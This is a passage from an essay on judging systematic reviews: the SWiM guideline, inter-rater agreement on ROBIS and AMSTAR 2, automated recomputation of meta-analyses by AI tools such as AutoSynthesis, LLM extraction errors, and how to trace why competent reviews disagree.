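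Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) estimate that 32% of health-related reviews of interventions contain no meta-analysis. Their nine-item guideline for such reviews, *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, requires authors to describe how they combined the results, what criteria they used to prioritize some studies, and which characteristics they used to order the studies in the text and tables. These details make it easier for readers to challenge the emphasis and order.

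Authors must also word their findings to fit the question that their method can answer. Campbell and colleagues match methods with questions:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | What is the average effect? |
| Summarising the effect estimates, for example with a median | What is the range of observed effects? |
| Combining p-values | Is there an effect in at least one study? |
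| Counting by direction | Is there any evidence of an effect? |

These distinctions would have helped in the school-spending dispute of 1994, when the two sides were partly answering different questions.

SWiM is a reporting guideline, so an author can follow all nine items and still choose a poor method. But it can encourage good practice. *Early Childhood Movement- and Arts-Based Experiences and Executive Functions*, a recent review of young children's activities, followed the guideline and ruled out counting by p-value. It also filed every result under a study number, so that a project with several designs could appear in more than one group of studies without being counted twice.

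The authors chose that precaution themselves. No AMSTAR 2 question, ROBIS synthesis question or SWiM item is specifically about whether several reports describe the same trial. An assessor could raise the problem under a general question about methods, but would first have to suspect it.

### How well raters agree

Two people using these instruments often reach different answers, especially about the synthesis. In a pilot of ROBIS, two reviewers independently gave eight systematic reviews five ratings each. They agreed on 26 of the 40 ratings, or 65%. They disagreed most often about the synthesis, on five of the eight reviews. Most of the 14 disagreements were between "unclear" and a definite rating, and only four were between "high" and "low". They disagreed on only two of the 20 ratings for Cochrane reviews, perhaps because those reviews describe their methods more fully.

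Raw agreement can be misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *An overview of systematic reviews of complementary and alternative therapies for fibromyalgia*, two raters using ROBIS agreed 60% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. The raters also found reviews without a meta-analysis hard to assess.

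AMSTAR 2 did better in its developers' own test, in which three pairs of raters assessed 54 reviews and 46 of the 50 kappa values showed moderate agreement or better. But *Can AMSTAR also be applied to systematic reviews of non-randomized studies?* (Pieper, Mathes and Eikermann, 2014) found the same weakness in the original AMSTAR as the ROBIS pilot had found in ROBIS. Overall reliability was 0.76, but it was 0.58 or lower for the questions on how the reviewers had combined the studies and whether their conclusions reflected study quality.

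The largest comparison is *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (Lunny, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Of the 200 reviews, 81% were rated at high risk of bias on ROBIS, and 73% fell into the two lowest categories of AMSTAR 2. Eighteen reviews (9%) were rated good on one tool and bad on the other, mainly because some questions appear in only one of the tools. A review can be rated lower for lacking a protocol, for example, and still reach the right conclusion, so these figures don't show how many of the conclusions were wrong.

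Raters agreed more than 70% of the time on about three quarters of the questions, and at least 59% of the time on every question. These figures probably give a favourable picture, because Lunny and colleagues wrote extra decision rules, trained the raters extensively, had senior assessors check most of their work, and did not correct for chance. Two raters who each answered "No" to a random 80% of questions would agree 68% of the time by chance.

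AMSTAR 2 also takes a median of 51 minutes to complete and ROBIS 64, not counting the time to read the review. According to Kolaski and colleagues, ROBIS may require some knowledge of the subject, because the assessor has to judge whether a flaw would affect the findings. A disagreement between raters can still be useful if it leads them to discuss a doubtful step, but a single rater's "low risk" is not strong evidence that the synthesis is sound.

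### How far software can recompute a verdict

Software can do the arithmetic reliably once it has the right numbers, and AI systems now try to supply those too. In July 2026, *AutoSynthesis* tested one such system on whether messages from language models persuade people more than messages from humans or other controls. The paper compared the system's answer with a meta-analysis by human reviewers, two of whom had also worked on the system. The effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the language models' messages were more persuasive.

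| | Human reviewers | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| p | 0.53 | below 0.001 |

The system's creators describe the two results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier research on reanalysis. That tolerance is too wide here, because both effects are themselves smaller than 0.20. Readers would conclude from the human review that there is no clear difference, but from the automated one that language models are more persuasive.

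The choice of studies explains part of the gap. AutoSynthesis found five of the seven studies in the human review and added three others. One was too recent for the human reviewers' search, so including it was reasonable. Another did not belong because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. Extraction may also have contributed. The seven estimates that appeared in both analyses had a correlation of 0.69, and the human figures were more spread out than the system's, but seven estimates are too few to be sure.

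AutoSynthesis also checked its result by leaving out one study at a time, and the pooled effect stayed between 0.13 and 0.16. This check could not show that other reviewers had reached a different verdict. As with the counting report, a stable result was a poor guide to whether the verdict was right.

Still, the run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50, whereas a manual systematic review often takes over 1,000 hours of work. At that price, an editor could do the same for every submitted review and look into any large discrepancy.

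Checking an existing report is easier than writing a new review because the program does not have to search for studies, but it still has to extract the results from the cited papers. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested this step with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields. They scored the models with F1, which is 1 if a model extracts everything correctly and adds nothing false. The average F1 was about 0.7 for a study's country or sample size. It was 0.00 for both models on complete records, which link two variables to the right statistical method, conditions and effect size.

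The exact zero is doubtful, because Tan and D'Souza also report that the models found 32 to 45% of the complete records in some groups of papers. But their examples show why the task is hard. In about 16% of the false variable pairs, a model had swapped cause and outcome. In other cases, a model attached a real number to the wrong analysis, often when a paper analysed the same variables several times.

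Small omissions can make a total wrong. The two models correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20% of the time, although they extracted sample sizes fairly well. The scoring was strict, since a slightly wrong average counted as a failure even if it would not have changed a verdict. The papers were also harder than a typical drug trial paper, as some reported dozens of correlations, and the models are about a year old. Both models did better on average with one paper at a time than with all the papers at once.

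AutoSynthesis reads papers individually, checks each extracted number against the text and leaves the statistics to ordinary code. This design should avoid some of the errors that Tan and D'Souza found. For now, a sensible division of labour is for a model to draft the results table, a person to check it against the papers, and software to recompute the verdict. Correct calculations alone cannot settle whether two trials are similar enough to combine, and Kolaski and colleagues likewise warn that automation should not displace the interpretive part of a review.

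### When competent reviewers disagree

All these checks depend on the assumption that a better verdict exists. A sceptic might object that competent reviewers often disagree, so a recomputed verdict is just another opinion.

Conflicting reviews are common. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* compared 40 pairs of meta-analyses on heart disease, each pair covering the same treatment and outcome. The results disagreed in 15 pairs. *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses* describes the literature on vitamin D and fractures, where a 2012 meta-analysis was the 21st on the subject but identified only 14 relevant randomised trials. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* examined 21 articles written mainly to choose between conflicting reviews.

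But many of these reviewers did not use the same studies. In the 40 pairs, only 129 of the 344 trials appeared in both a Cochrane and a non-Cochrane review. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of trials, so we can learn little from the pairs about what happens when reviewers combine identical evidence. The two ivermectin teams' different ratings of the Niaee trial are better evidence of a difference in judgement, but they are only one example.

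When two reviews disagree, it helps to find where they first differ. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 8*, a guide for policymakers, recommends a series of questions by Alejandro Jadad and colleagues. The reader starts by asking whether the reviews address the same question and, if so, whether they include the same studies. The disagreement may also come from differences in the data they extracted, their ratings of study quality or their statistical methods. Some of these differences are mistakes, such as a duplicated trial, and correcting them ends the disagreement.

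When people can reasonably disagree about which method to use, an author can report the result from each defensible one. The reanalysis of rosiglitazone with patient-level data did this and found odds ratios for heart attacks from 1.07 to 1.30. Every method pointed towards harm, but the size of the risk and its statistical significance depended on the method. By reporting only one result, the researchers could truthfully have called it either significant or not significant. Reporting the range makes it harder to choose the most convenient answer and helps critics see which choices are worth arguing about.

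The range of estimates across methods leaves out chance variation, so it is not a confidence interval. The confidence interval around the main rosiglitazone estimate was much wider than the range across methods. If all the trials share a flaw, every estimate in the range may be too high or too low. An author can also narrow the range by trying only similar methods, or widen it by including bad ones.

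The range should include only results from defensible methods, so it excludes the result of adding up the rosiglitazone patients. For the five small trials, a fair range of pooled effects would be about 0.25 to 0.29. No reasonable way of combining the five effect sizes leads to the conclusion that the treatment does not work, so that conclusion is not a cautious reading of the low end of the range.
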